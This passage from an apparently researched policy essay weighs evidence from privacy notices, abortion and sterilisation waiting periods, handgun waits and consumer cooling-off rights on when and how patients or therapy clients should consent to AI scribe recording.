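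Some people struggle to understand or remember a consent request whenever it is made. For *Patient and proxies' attitudes towards deferred consent in randomised trials*, researchers spoke to stroke patients and relatives who had given consent only after the emergency treatment. Many had trouble remembering and understanding the consent conversation. Stroke patients in a 2008 study had much the same trouble even though they were asked for consent before treatment was assigned, so the timing may not have been the cause.

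Reading the leaflet or asking questions before signing may matter more than having extra time. In *Informed consent for research obtained during the intensive care unit stay*, 44 patients answered questions roughly ten days after joining a trial, and only 14 could recall both its purpose and its risk. Of the 31 who had read the leaflet or asked a question before signing, 13 could recall both, compared with one of the 13 who had done neither. This doesn't prove that reading helped, because the more alert or interested patients may have both read more and remembered more. Still, extra time probably won't help someone much if they neither read nor ask questions.

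Satisfaction seems to differ little with timing. *Patient's views of the consent process for groin hernia repair* reports a survey of 61 British patients, 23 of whom signed in the clinic and 38 on the day of the operation. In the clinic group, 87% were happy with the time, the explanation and the lack of pressure, compared with 76% of the same-day group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. More of the clinic group said that someone had explained pain control (91% against 66%) and had explained the anaesthetic in simple words (96% against 76%). Both differences were only just statistically significant, and the researchers compared at least ten items, so one of the two may be due to chance.

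Most of the hernia patients (64%) preferred to sign in the clinic. All 15 who preferred to sign on the day of the operation had done so, which suggests that some people come to like whatever arrangement they had. *Factors Influencing the Quality and Extent of the Informed Consent Process*, a survey of 239 surgical patients in Oman, found no statistical differences between patients who received the details at an outpatient visit and those who received them on the ward. Only nine patients were dissatisfied, so satisfaction could hardly have differed much.

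Women invited to join a trial during childbirth had stronger views. In the interviews for *Women's experiences of receiving information about and consenting or declining to participate*, most of those who had heard about the trial in the second trimester thought the timing was good. Those who first heard about it after labour had begun generally wished they had known during pregnancy, and some had felt too tired or vulnerable to think. Labour is a far worse time to make a decision than the start of a routine appointment, so a complaint from women who had received the information late in pregnancy is more relevant to recording. They had wanted to think of questions and ask them at the next visit, but they had no more visits. A message the day before an appointment has the same weakness, because the patient has an evening to think of questions but usually nobody to ask until the doctor is ready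 to start.

There is little evidence on anxiety, and most of it concerns how much people are told, not when. *Primer on adult patient satisfaction in perioperative settings* cites a survey of 170 patients in which more detailed information before surgery was associated with more anxiety, and randomised trials in which more detail did not make children or their parents more anxious. The trials deserve more weight because anxious patients may ask for more detail, though adults facing their own operation may react differently. A recording probably frightens most people less than an operation does. A therapy client who reads about data storage the night before a session could still arrive worried, but nobody seems to have measured this.

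### How quickly a warning wears off

Privacy researchers have looked more closely at the difference between informing people and letting them act on the information. *Uninformed Consent* (Adjerid, 2018) describes two experiments, which Adjerid and colleagues first published in 2013, on whether a simple privacy notice changes how much people disclose about themselves. Under some conditions, people disclosed less after reading that their answers would have weaker protection, which is how lawmakers hope notices will work.

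In one experiment, the researchers tried to disrupt the effect by varying what people could compare the notice with, while keeping the actual risk the same. How much people disclosed depended on whether the protection looked better or worse by comparison. By that logic, a clinic that cut its retention period from 90 days to 30 might reassure patients more than one that had always kept recordings for 30 days.

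In the other experiment, the researchers added small distractions unrelated to the risk, including a delay of about 15 seconds between the notice and the decision, and the notice's effect disappeared. The delay gave a short companion article its title, *Gone in 15 seconds* (2013).

Few people forget a plain warning in 15 seconds, so participants had probably just stopped thinking about it. Someone could therefore pass a comprehension test on a notice and still behave as if they had never read it. Adjerid measured what people disclosed, not what they understood, so the finding applies most directly to what patients say once the recording is running. The delay in the experiment was also empty time, whereas some patients with a whole evening will use it to ask a relative or reread the message.

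A separate set of experiments used a smartphone history quiz app to test how well people remembered a privacy notice. Some participants installed and played the app on their own phones, while others went through a simulated version in a web survey. Some saw the notice in the app store before installing, and others saw it when the app started, while they were playing or after they had finished. After a distraction or a delay, everyone tried to recall its contents.

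People remembered significantly more when the notice appeared during play than when it appeared in the app store. The researchers then rewrote the app-store notice in several ways and tested the new versions in another web survey. These improved recall, but people still remembered less than when a notice appeared during play.

Recency may explain part of the difference, since people who saw the notice in the store had seen it longer before the test. Recall is also only a rough measure of understanding. For an AI scribe, the portal message or registration form corresponds to the app-store notice, and the doctor's remark on starting the recording corresponds to the notice during play. Patients have more at stake than people playing a quiz, so they may remember the portal message better than players remembered the app-store notice, but they also have to remember it for a day instead of a few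 minutes.

Florian Schaub and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon reviewed the research on privacy notices and recommend telling people when the software needs access. Their examples of such access include recording audio and video, according to Campus Technology's *Research* (2016). Schaub expects a warning that an app is trying to open the contact list to work better than a mention at installation, according to Carnegie Mellon University.

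### Timing matters less when someone gives a reason

A well-timed request helps people see why an app is making it. Someone who has just tapped a microphone icon knows why the app is asking to use the microphone. A good explanation might make the reason just as clear at any time, and Elbitar (2025), in *Understanding User Consent Choices*, tested this with 473 people. They tried interactive mock-ups of 30 real apps, each of which asked for one permission, such as the microphone, camera or location. The request came either upfront or in context, when the person reached the feature that needed it. Half of the versions also gave a one-sentence reason, in the form "This app requires access to your camera to [specific purpose]."

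Afterwards, people rated how informed their decision was and how clear the request's purpose was. The table shows how many points each version gained over an upfront request with no reason, estimated with Elbitar's statistical model.

| Request | Feeling informed | Clarity of purpose |
|---|---|---|
| In context, no reason | +0.30 | +0.36 |
| Upfront, with a reason | +0.66 | +0.93 |
| In context, with a reason | +0.59 | +0.92 |

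Giving people a reason helped about twice as much as choosing the right moment to ask. When people had a reason, timing made almost no difference. Neither timing nor reasons significantly changed how much control people felt they had.

These are only self-ratings, and the memory check was less encouraging. When people tried to repeat the reason, 49% of their answers were correct and 45% were unrelated to it. In addition, 37% of participants thought the reason had come from the phone's operating system, when the app's developer had written it. Patients who see their clinic's name on a portal message could similarly assume that the clinic itself keeps the recording.

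People also agreed more often when the app asked in context and gave a reason. They granted 92% of those requests, compared with 74% of upfront requests without a reason. The reasons may have persuaded people because they described what the app would do for the user without mentioning storage or sharing. The fuller description of the scribe, by contrast, put off patients in New York. A clinic could likewise raise its agreement rate by telling patients about a benefit, such as the doctor being able to look at them instead of a screen.

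Elbitar's upfront requests came shortly before the ones in context, within one sitting. The experiment therefore shows that giving a reason can substitute for good timing when the gap is short, but it did not test whether the reason's effect would last until the next day.

### A portal message the day before

Suppose a clinic sends patients a request through its portal 24 hours before the appointment, explaining who receives the audio, how long the company keeps it and what happens if they refuse. Many patients won't open it. In the sign-up experiment with the fictitious social network, about a quarter of people opened the privacy policy. If a quarter of patients opened the message and half of those could repeat its content the next day, about 13 in 100 would start the appointment knowing what was in it.

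That is probably too pessimistic, because people take messages from their own clinic more seriously than a website's small print. Presentation matters too. *Bolder is Better* (Ebert, Ackermann and Scheppler) tested concise notices in a fictitious fitness app and found that the more conspicuous ones raised awareness. But even if 80% of patients opened the message and 70% of those remembered it, only 56 in 100 would have the facts in mind when the recording began.

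Whether asking early helps depends largely on whether patients can answer in the portal. If there are yes and no buttons under the text, patients decide while they are reading, before the warning's effect fades. The evidence then favours asking early, because patients have the facts on the screen and nobody is waiting. If the portal only informs them and the doctor asks the next day, the warning's effect has a day to fade, and most patients will decide based on what the doctor tells them in the room. An early refusal can also be undone there, as XY's was.

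A law could require notice 24 hours ahead, the interval in Florida's failed bills, without requiring a reminder. Patients who read the notice carefully would benefit, especially those with something private to discuss, because they could refuse in advance or plan what to leave out. Most other patients would probably understand no more when the recording started than they do now. Some might understand less, because a therapist with proof of notice on file has less reason to mention the recording aloud.

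The effect would weaken further in weekly therapy if one notice covered the whole course of treatment, because people can forget even a long explanation within weeks. In *Patient and Proxy Recall After Providing Written or Oral Informed Consent*, staff in Geneva spent an average of 24 minutes explaining a trial to patients, whose median age was 83, or to their relatives. A month later, 32% of those who answered did not know that they or their relative were taking part. Younger therapy clients would probably remember better, but few will get such a long explanation of a note-taking tool.

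Researchers could easily miss this weakness if they tested clients straight after the portal message. Scores might well be higher than after a hurried request in the room, making the rule look successful. In a fairer test, researchers would ask the same questions of everyone the clinic had messaged, including those who never opened the message, when the therapist starts recording.

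## What happened where laws imposed a wait before a decision?

Florida's bills to require a 24-hour wait before an AI-recorded therapy session failed, so nobody has been able to study such a rule. But American legislators have imposed waits before abortions, sterilisations and handgun purchases, and some of these have been in force for decades. A wait might leave people better informed, make them more certain or change their minds. It might also only delay them, or stop them getting what they had decided on. Researchers have measured delay and loss of access fairly well, certainty less well and understanding hardly at all.

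### The case for time to reflect on abortion

Supporters of abortion waiting periods argue that the decision is serious and irreversible, so women should have time to take in information before they make it. Myers (2021), in *Cooling off or Burdened?*, quotes several governors who signed such laws. Gary Herbert of Utah wanted a woman "to fully weigh her options and the implications of that decision". Mary Fallin of Oklahoma spoke of helping women get information "before making a decision they can't take back". Dennis Daugaard of South Dakota also hoped that thinking about alternatives would reduce the number of abortions. A fall in abortions would meet Daugaard's goal without showing whether women had weighed their options.

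The US Supreme Court accepted the argument for time to reflect in 1992, when it upheld Pennsylvania's 24-hour wait before an abortion as "surely a small cost to impose". The Court had little evidence either way, because courts had struck down most earlier waits before anyone could study them. A federal judge who blocked Tennessee's wait in 2020 called the idea that women must calm down before a procedure they have chosen "highly insulting and paternalistic". The research described here predates 2022, when the Supreme Court let states set their own abortion laws, and many state rules have changed since.

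### What the Utah women did

In 2012 Utah became the first state to enforce a 72-hour wait before an abortion. A woman had to hear the state's information in person at least that long beforehand, which usually meant two trips. For *Utah's 72‐Hour Waiting Period for Abortion*, Roberts, Turok and Belusa (2016) recruited 500 women at four clinics as they arrived for the information visit. The women filled in a survey before hearing any of the information, and interviewers phoned them three weeks later.

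Of the 309 women the interviewers reached, 86% had had the abortion and 8% no longer wanted one. The wait had pushed one woman past her clinic's time limit. The rest had miscarried, had found out they were not pregnant, were still trying to get an abortion, or were undecided.

Supporters of the law focused on the 8%. Gayle Ruzicka, president of the conservative Utah Eagle Forum, pointed to them as women who had changed their minds (KUER, 2016). Steve Eliason, who sponsored the law, told KQED that nobody had expected every woman to change her mind, and asked, "Even if it's effective for a handful of people, what's the rush?"

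The first survey suggests that most of the 8% already had doubts about an abortion before hearing the state's information. Of 27 women (the 25 who no longer wanted an abortion, the one who was undecided and the one who missed the limit), 11 said at that point that they would prefer to have the baby. Another nine preferred an abortion but felt conflicted about it. Only seven were settled on an abortion.

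The study had no comparison group, so this finding doesn't settle the argument. In earlier studies at clinics with a wait of two hours or less, between 2% and 7% of women who came for an abortion did not have one. The Utah figure was 14%, so the law may have had some effect. But seven of the Utah women who had not had an abortion were still trying to get one when the interviewers phoned, and some had gone to the information visit only to explore their options. The researchers also lost touch with more than a third of the women they had recruited.

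Asked in another part of the interviews about the hardest part of waiting, 8% of the women mentioned questioning their decision and 6% mentioned dwelling on it. The campaign group Secular Pro-Life cites these answers in support of the law, arguing in *Utah’s 72-hour waiting period prevents abortions* that these women were using the time as the legislators intended. Some probably were, but the most common answer, given by 22%, was wanting it to be over.

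### Certainty is not the same as knowledge

A year later, the same team tried to separate the effect of the visit from the effect of the wait. In *Do 72-Hour Waiting Periods and Two-Visit Requirements for Abortion Affect Women's Certainty?* (Roberts, Belusa and Turok, 2017), interviewers asked about each in turn.

| | More certain | Less certain | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Because of the information visit | 29% | 5% | 63% |
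| Because of the 72-hour wait | 17% | 8% | 74% |

The women who became more certain at the visit mostly credited what they had learned about the procedure, the staff they had met and finding that the clinic was safe. Among women who were already highly conflicted, the wait made a third less certain, compared with 4% of those with little conflict. The women reported these changes from memory weeks later, and because of a programming error, interviewers asked how "sure" women were after the visit but how "certain" they were after the wait. The difference in wording probably matters less than the reliance on memory.

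On average, the same group of women reported little uncertainty for a wait to resolve. Ralph, Foster and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring decisional certainty among women seeking abortion*, gave them the Decisional Conflict Scale, which has 16 statements, such as "I feel sure about what to choose", and runs from 0 (no conflict) to 100. The women averaged 15.5. In other studies, the average was 17.4 for women deciding on a mastectomy after a cancer diagnosis, 26.2 for women considering antidepressants in pregnancy, and 35.7 for men choosing a treatment for prostate cancer, a decision for which no state requires a 72-hour wait.

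That comparison is limited because the Utah women had already booked a visit and may have done most of their deciding by then. Jovel, Cartwright and colleagues (2021), in *Abortion Waiting Periods and Decision Certainty Among People Searching Online*, recruited people earlier, through advertisements shown when they searched Google for abortion care. Their 750 participants were less certain than the Utah women, with average scores of 25 to 26. Four weeks later the scores had barely changed, and people in states with a waiting period had not gained significantly more certainty than people in states without one.

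None of these results measures understanding. The Decisional Conflict Scale records how informed and how sure people feel, and the cancer patients in Boston showed that this feeling can be a poor guide to what people know. Roberts and her colleagues did test knowledge. They asked the women to choose between a true and a false statement about each of five common myths, for example that abortion causes breast cancer. The average score was 0.62 out of 1, and a woman who answered "don't know" every time would have got 0.5, so there was plenty to learn. But the women took this test at the start and the researchers report no second test after the wait, so the study can't show whether Utah's 72-hour wait left them better informed.

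### How three days became eight

Women in Utah waited eight days on average between the information visit and the abortion, longer than the law required. Among those who waited more than 72 hours, 48% said the clinic had no earlier appointment, 19% had to make practical arrangements, and only 6% had wanted more time to think. Women interviewed for *Spatial dimensions of telemedicine and abortion access* often learned about the wait only when they called to book, so they couldn't plan around it.

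The information visit cost the women an average of $44, and their household income averaged about $22,000 a year. To arrange the visit, 6% had to tell someone, such as an employer or relative, that they were seeking an abortion. In separate research by Jessica Sanders and colleagues, nearly two-thirds of women who had abortions in Utah reported some harm from the requirement, according to George Washington University's *New in Women's Health Issues* (2016).

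In 2015, Tennessee began requiring women to receive in-person counseling from a physician and then wait 48 hours before an abortion. In *New Evidence on the Effects of Mandatory Waiting Periods for Abortion*, Lindo and Pineda-Torres (2019) compared changes in Tennessee with changes over the same years in states whose rules stayed the same. They estimate that the law raised the share of abortions in the second trimester, when the procedure is riskier and more expensive, by 48% to 73%. Tennessee's share had been lower than that of the comparison states, and the increase brought it roughly level with them. The estimates were too uncertain to show whether the total number of abortions changed. They also calculate that extra fees, travel, childcare and lost wages could cost some women more than $900 in total. Lindo had been an expert witness in a lawsuit over the law, but the research came after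 that work ended.

The most useful comparison for AI recording comes from Myers, who studied every state that had introduced a wait since 1992. Some states let women receive the information by phone or post, so they needed only one trip. Others required a first visit in person. Both kinds of law give women time to reflect, so if women use that time, both should have an effect. The table shows the estimated change after each kind of law began.

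| | One trip | Two trips |
|---|---|---|
| Share of abortions in the second trimester | Up 3.2% in the first full year | Up 19.1% |
| Abortions among residents | No lasting fall | Down 8.9% |
| Births | Up 0.5% | Up 1.5% |

Most of the "missing" abortions in two-trip states were probably due to a loss of access, not a change of mind. Myers found that two-trip laws raised births to women under 30 by 2.3% in the counties nearest to an abortion provider and by 7.8% in the farthest. The laws also had a bigger effect in poor counties (4.5%) than in the least poor (1.6%). The two kinds of law may differ in more than travel, because counselling in person may be more persuasive than a phone call. But it's hard to see why women would reflect more deeply the farther they live from a clinic, whereas distance clearly makes it harder to get there twice.

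The one-trip result is just as informative. Information plus a compulsory 24 hours, with no extra journey, changed very little in either direction.

### Thirty days before sterilisation

The American rule on sterilisation arose from operations on people who had not consented. In the early 1970s, doctors sterilised two Black sisters, the Relfs, after telling their mother that the girls were getting a contraceptive injection. Liana Woskie and Kimberly Turner describe the case and its consequences in The Laconia Daily Sun. A federal court found in 1974 that federally funded clinics had sterilised minors and others who could not legally consent, and that clinics often presented the operation as a condition of keeping welfare benefits. Such clinics had sterilised between 100,000 and 150,000 girls and women a year, most of them poor and Black.

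The sterilization rules that followed still apply to Medicaid. A patient must be at least 21 and must sign the federal form between 30 and 180 days before the operation. If the baby comes early or the patient needs emergency abdominal surgery, the wait can be as short as 72 hours. The form, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Appendix to Subpart F of Part 441*, states that patients who refuse will not lose any federal benefits or their right to future care.

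A 30-day wait protects against some kinds of abuse better than others. If a caseworker threatens a woman with losing her welfare, she has a month to learn, including from the consent form itself, that the threat is empty. The wait also protects a woman whom staff press for an answer during labour, because a signature given that day is normally invalid. It would have done less for the Relfs' mother, who had been lied to, because it could have helped only if someone had told her the truth in the meantime.

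Woskie and Turner compared the United States with countries that had similar trends and found that the court case and the reforms slowed the rise in sterilisation without reversing it. The national rate had risen from about 5% in 1970 to about 13% in 1975, and it resumed rising after a short pause. They saw no meaningful change among younger Black women in the South, the group most at risk. But these figures count every sterilisation, wanted or unwanted, so they don't show how many coerced operations the rule prevented. If it stopped only those, the total might hardly have changed. For the same reason, a clinic can't judge a consent step by counting signatures.

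The loss of access is easier to see. According to *Contraception Use in Patients With Unfulfilled Permanent Postpartum Contraception Requests*, 30% to 50% of patients who want to be sterilised after giving birth leave hospital without the operation, which is more than 350,000 people a year. Some have private insurance, so the federal rule doesn't cover them, and the reasons include anaemia, busy operating rooms and patients deciding to put it off. But several studies found that the most common reason was the lack of a valid Medicaid form. *Outcomes for Women Denied Postpartum Tubal Ligation During the Initial COVID-19 Surge* cites a study in which 17% of high-risk patients who could not get the operation were pregnant again within 27 months. Ms. Magazine's *Reformed Consent* attributes 29,000 unintended pregnancies a year to the wait, but that number must depend heavily on assumptions about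 who would otherwise have had the operation.

A patient has to sign the form during pregnancy, so if she starts prenatal care late, or changes doctor and loses the paperwork, she can miss the deadline without ever having doubted her decision. *Neighbourhood socioeconomic position, prenatal care and fulfilment of postpartum permanent contraception* gives the rule as one plausible reason why women on lower incomes and women from ethnic minorities, whom the rule was written to protect, are less likely to get the operation they asked for.

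That is why the dispute over the rule has lasted. The National Health Law Program's *Comments on Sterilization Consent Form*, which 40 other organisations joined, defends the policy as a "much-needed protection" against a practice with a long history. Reformers argue in *Understanding and Improving Federal Sterilization Policies* that the policy has created barriers without ending coercion. *Re-Evaluating the Medicaid Sterilization Consent Process* (2025) also calls for changes to the form. Ms. Magazine cites reports of women in immigration detention who had hysterectomies without consenting as a sign that the protections don't work. These reports are weaker evidence than they seem, because no waiting period will stop a surgeon who ignores consent altogether, and nobody knows how many abuses there would have been without the rule.

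In 2024 researchers held ten group deliberations in which low-income people of reproductive age learned about the federal sterilization consent policy, asked questions and discussed the options. *In Informed Deliberations, Patients Call for Revision* (2025) reports that participants wanted the policy changed. *Final Federal Sterilization Consent Recommendations* (2023) includes a modest proposal to keep the consent form valid for 365 days instead of 180. The proposal keeps an expiry date because people's circumstances change and a lapsed form prompts a new conversation. Colorado's therapy law sets no expiry date, so a client's consent to recording can last for years.

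There seems to be no direct test of whether the 30-day wait improves understanding. The available evidence concerns the consent form, and in Zite and Wallace's trial women learned less from it than from a simpler version. A month's wait does little to help a woman who couldn't follow the form she signed and has nothing else to read.

### Handguns and passing impulses

Some states make handgun buyers wait for a different reason. Someone who buys a gun in rage or despair knows what it does, but may use it before the feeling passes. A delay of a few days may give the feeling enough time to pass.

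Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2017), in *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths*, used every change in state waiting-period laws from 1970 to 2014 to compare gun deaths in states with and without waiting periods. They estimate that waiting periods cut gun homicides by about 17%, or roughly 750 deaths a year in the 16 states and the District of Columbia that had them. They also estimate that gun suicides fell by 7% to 11%, depending on which factors they adjusted for.

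The Brady Act, a federal law, created something close to a natural experiment in 1994 by imposing a wait of up to five days on gun purchases in states that had no such rule. A computerised check replaced the wait in 1998. Gun homicides fell in those states relative to the others. The Act also required background checks, which makes the effect of the wait harder to isolate, and homicide rates in the early 1990s were high and changing for many reasons. The evidence is also indirect, because nobody observed whether buyers calmed down during the wait. Even so, this is the best evidence for any of the three kinds of wait, and the benefit doesn't depend on buyers learning anything.

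### When a wait can help

A waiting period helps people decide only if something changes while they wait. Some gun buyers are in a mood that fades on its own, and a woman under pressure to be sterilised may get away from the person pressuring her. The women in Utah mostly gained information, which came from the visit rather than the wait. If nothing changes, the wait only delays what people have already chosen, and if the rule adds a journey or a form with a deadline, some of them never get it.

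It also matters whether the person has to act when the wait ends. A woman in Utah had to return to the clinic, and a gun buyer has to return to the shop, so anyone who has second thoughts can stay at home. If a rule collects the signature first and requires nothing after the wait, people get the same number of hours but have to object if they change their minds.

### A 24-hour wait before an AI-recorded therapy session

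Clients who agree to a recording are more likely to be distracted by the appointment than acting on impulse, and they would be just as distracted a day later. The exception is an urgent first visit. Somebody who calls a therapist the morning after an assault may agree to anything in order to be seen, and what they say in that first hour may be the last thing they would want on a company's server. Florida's wait would have kept that hour off the server without delaying the visit, which would have protected the client without improving their understanding. A clinician could object that an accurate record matters most in a crisis, when the notes may have to document a risk of suicide, but therapists have written those notes by hand until now, and an AI draft would need careful checking anyway.

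A wait is less likely to help by giving clients new information. They will learn nothing new in a day unless the therapist sends information or they look for it themselves, and the evidence on early notices suggests that many clients won't read what they are sent or will have stopped thinking about it by the session. The women in Utah gained certainty from meeting the staff and learning what would happen. A new therapy client 24 hours before the first session has not met the therapist and may not know yet what they will talk about. By the second session they have met the therapist and know what they will talk about, so a wait would do more good then than before the first session.

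The abortion studies may understate how much a wait could affect consent to recording. Most of the women in Utah had thought hard about their decision before they reached the clinic, so a 72-hour wait could add little. Hardly anyone has thought about an AI scribe before being asked, so there is more room for second thoughts. But the quarter of New York patients who withdrew their agreement did so within a single survey, after reading a fuller description. They needed more facts, and it's not clear that waiting overnight would have had the same effect.

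A wait helps mainly by relieving pressure to consent. Patients who would refuse in an app rarely refuse in front of a doctor, and a client who answers from home doesn't have to refuse the therapist in person. Florida's bills would have relieved some of this pressure for new clients, who would usually have had to sign before meeting the therapist. The benefit for existing clients is doubtful. A therapist could hand over the form at the end of one session for use in the next, and the client would sign with the therapist watching. The 24-hour wait would then help only clients who were willing to reopen the subject face to face. Putting the wait between the notice and the signature would avoid this problem, because a client with doubts could leave the form unsigned.

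The burden on clients should be much lighter than in the other cases. Therapists can send the form electronically, so clients don't need an extra trip, as under the one-trip abortion laws. A client who misses the deadline still has the session, with handwritten notes, while a Medicaid patient who misses the deadline for sterilization consent may become pregnant again.

This depends on the clinic carrying on as usual without the recording. Utah gives reason for caution, because women there who waited longer than 72 hours most often blamed a lack of earlier appointments. A therapist who relies on an AI scribe might prefer to offer new clients appointments at least a day ahead, so that they can always sign the form in time. Florida's bills had no provision against this, and Colorado's ban on denying therapy might not prevent it either. Clients who need an appointment quickly or can't easily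 sign a form online would be the most likely to lose out, much as some women now can't get sterilised because they started prenatal care late.

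## Do people use a right to cancel afterwards?

Florida's bills would have given people time to reconsider before the recording. A cooling-off period lets them reconsider after they agree, so nobody has to wait. In 1968 the US House of Representatives voted to make lenders disclose their terms at least three days before taking a borrower's home as security. House and Senate negotiators replaced this with a right to cancel within three days of signing and did not explain the change in their report, as Sovern recounts in *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods* (2014).

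### Why buyers may change their minds

The first cooling-off laws dealt mainly with door-to-door selling. Britain passed one in 1964 and Michigan followed in 1965. Householders couldn't walk away from a seller as they could in a shop, and many felt rude asking a visitor to leave. Some sellers got through the door by pretending to conduct a survey or deliver a free gift. Before the internet, buyers at home also had no easy way to compare prices until the seller had gone. A few days to cancel would let the pressure wear off and give buyers time to check what they couldn't during the visit.

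In 1972 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, adopted a national rule on door-to-door sales. The FTC says the rule gives buyers three business days to cancel a sale of more than $25. It also covers sales in workplaces and rented hotel rooms. Sellers must explain the right to cancel both in writing and aloud (FTC 2015). Other American cooling-off laws often require only written notice.

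The EU gives consumers 14 days to withdraw from a contract made online, by phone or away from the trader's premises, with some exceptions, according to the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2017)259* (2017). The European consumer organisation BEUC (2016) argues that online shoppers need this right so they can inspect the goods, and that doorstep buyers need it because they may face surprise and pressure.

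### What American sellers reported

Sovern, a law professor at St. John's University in New York, studied whether anybody used these rights. In 2010 three research assistants phoned 1,875 American businesses that probably had to offer a right to cancel. Only 200 answered questions, 175 home improvement contractors and 25 gyms. Of the 200, 155 said they gave customers written notice of this right, and together they had given at least 162,546 notices.

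Hardly any customers had used the right to cancel. Thirty-five percent of these sellers said that buyers never cancelled within three days, another 29% said that fewer than 1% did, and only 3% said that 10% or more did. By comparison, returns to American shops came to 8.77% of sales in 2012, although that figure includes unwanted gifts and things people had tried at home.

About a third of the sellers never mentioned the right aloud. One said that mentioning it might prompt customers to cancel, and the survey suggests this seller was right. Among sellers who relied on the written notice alone, 53% said buyers never cancelled, compared with 27% of those who also told buyers in person, a statistically significant difference.

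The sellers who spoke were also more likely to report that at least 1% of buyers cancelled (43% against 20%), but part of that gap comes from how Sovern classified the answers. Eleven sellers, all in the group that spoke, gave answers such as "slim" or "very few", which Sovern counted as 1% to 5%. Counting them as below 1% would lower the 43% to about 33%.

Sovern suggests that telling customers aloud about the right to cancel works because many people don't read notices, and because a seller who mentions cancelling makes it seem acceptable. The survey can't prove this. One contractor mentioned the right in order to reassure hesitant customers, who are more likely to cancel anyway. The sellers may also have misremembered their figures, and the nine in ten businesses that didn't answer may include the ones that put the most pressure on customers.

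### Who cancels

The figures may also be low because so many of the sellers were contractors. Consumer Affairs Victoria's *Cooling-off periods in Victoria* (2009) reports a phone survey of 1,500 people in the Australian state. Eight percent had used a cooling-off right in the previous two years. Only 43% had bought or cancelled anything that carried one, so nearly one in five of those people had cancelled at least once. This is a share of people over two years, not of contracts, so it can't be compared directly with the American figures, but it shows that some buyers know how to cancel.

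Most of them had cancelled gas or electricity contracts, usually after a phone call or a visit from a salesperson. None had cancelled a building contract. People negotiate building contracts over a long period, and those with doubts tend to drop out before they sign.

Online shoppers seem to use their right to cancel readily. *Cooling-Off Hot Deals* criticises the EU's right of withdrawal because some people use it "chronically", which wastes packaging and transport. These shoppers can look at what they bought and send it back without facing a salesperson.

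### Four explanations for low use

Few cancellations could mean that buyers are satisfied, that they don't know about the right, or that they intend to use it but never do. They could also mean that sellers now offer better deals because they fear cancellations, a possibility Sovern raised in Marketplace's *Cooling off periods give consumers certain rights to change their mind* (2024). Telling buyers about the right more clearly, or asking each of them whether they still want the purchase, should have different effects depending on which explanation is correct.

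| Why few cancel | Tell buyers more clearly | Ask every buyer to choose again |
|---|---|---|
| They are satisfied | Little change | Little change |
| They don't know they can | More cancel | More cancel |
| Inertia, or reluctance to undo a decision | Little change | More cancel |
| Sellers offer better deals | Little change | Little change |

We can't distinguish satisfaction from better deals using this table. To separate them, researchers would have to compare buyers in places with and without the right to cancel.

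The best evidence that buyers are satisfied is a 1981 survey for the FTC, which questioned more than 1,400 consumers. No buyer had used the three-day right to cancel, and only 28 said they were less than very satisfied. Most had not received the item within the three days, so they had little to be unhappy about while they could still cancel. More recent buyers have been less content. *Misleading and high pressure unsolicited sales practices widespread*, from Australia's competition and consumer regulator (ACCC), reports that about 40% of people who had bought something after an unsolicited approach in the past two years regretted it. Some of them probably began to regret it only after the ten business days for cancelling had passed.

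This would not have shown up in complaints. The New Daily's *Telemarketers are using cooling-off periods against us* (2016) quotes a rate of about four complaints per 10,000 door-to-door sales.

Some buyers don't use the right to cancel because they don't know about it. A third of the Victorian buyers hadn't known about the cooling-off period when they bought, and Australian buyers told the ACCC that only 63% of salespeople had mentioned it. Of the Victorians who did cancel, 71% had heard about the right from the salesperson, which fits Sovern's finding about speech. But in the 1981 survey, nobody cancelled even though 80% of buyers said they had known of the right before agreeing.

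The strongest evidence for inertia is an experiment by Paul Harrison and Josh Newton of Deakin University, summarised in the Consumer Action Law Centre's *New research shows cooling off doesn’t work* (2016). In an online survey, 759 people made a choice and later had a chance to switch to an alternative. None of those who had to get in touch to switch did so, but 30% of those who were contacted and asked switched. The people who switched apparently preferred the alternative but would not have acted on their own.

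The consumer group that commissioned the experiment was campaigning for a change in the law, and switching in a survey is easier than cancelling a real contract. The question may also have led people to think switching was wise. A cancellation rate of zero is certainly too low to be realistic, as the Victorian survey shows. Still, the gap between zero and 30% is large, and it fits older research on how people become attached to what they have. In one experiment, researchers handed out mugs and candy bars at random, and about nine in ten people refused to swap.

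Embarrassment may also matter. Of the 28 less satisfied buyers in 1981, 87% did nothing, and 27% said one reason was that they didn't want to offend the salesperson.

The ACCC now recommends replacing the cooling-off period with an "opt-in" rule, under which a sale takes effect only if the buyer confirms it later, away from the salesperson. A buyer who does nothing would then no longer be bound by the sale. However, in the Deakin experiment, nobody who had to get in touch to confirm a choice did so, which suggests that some buyers would miss out on things they wanted.

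### Whether sellers behave better

A rarely used right to cancel could still protect buyers if sellers feared it. When the FTC was considering its rule, officials in several states reported that complaints had dropped sharply after their laws took effect. But Michigan's consumer council received 68 complaints about door-to-door sales in a year, even though the state already had a law. The buyer had asked to cancel within three business days in only seven of those cases.

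In the 1981 survey's rough comparison of telephone sales, 76.6% of buyers were very satisfied in states with a cooling-off law for such sales, against 69.6% elsewhere. The samples were small, and people in states with such a law were slightly less likely to think they could cancel, so the law may not have caused the difference. *Model-based Evaluation of Cooling-Off Policies* (Michel and Stenzel, 2019) shows mathematically that a compulsory cooling-off period doesn't always leave consumers better off.

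Sovern doubts that rare cancellations deter anyone, and 83% of the sellers who answered a question about cost said the right to cancel had cost them nothing or very little. Inspections seem to work better, at least for getting traders to supply information. In 2015, authorities in 28 European countries checked whether online shops gave customers the information the law requires. The share that complied rose from 37% to 88% after the checks, according to the European Commission's *Annexes to COM(2017)259* (2017).

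Sellers can use the right to their advantage. Harrison told The New Daily (2016) that sellers are trained to use the cooling-off period to win a signature. In Sovern's study, 31% of sellers thought buyers were more willing to buy because they could cancel. When the American lender First Alliance faced a lawsuit over a loan, its founder pointed out that the borrower had had two three-day periods to reject the loan.

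### A review-and-delete period after a session

None of the therapy laws in Illinois, Colorado or Maine includes a cooling-off period, but AI recording could have one. For example, a clinic could give patients seven days after each session to read the draft note and have the audio deleted. The vendor would not be allowed to put the recording to any secondary use during that time.

Consumer Affairs Victoria lists the conditions under which a cooling-off period is most likely to help buyers. AI recording meets several of them.

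| Condition in consumer law | After an AI-recorded session |
|---|---|
| People agree quickly or under pressure | Met: patients often decide in seconds, with the doctor waiting |
| They learn something new during the period | Met for what they said and what the note contains, but not for the vendor's terms |
| Waiting costs little | Met for secondary use, but not for the note, which other staff may need |
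| The right improves sellers' behaviour | Doubtful: deletions cost a clinic little |

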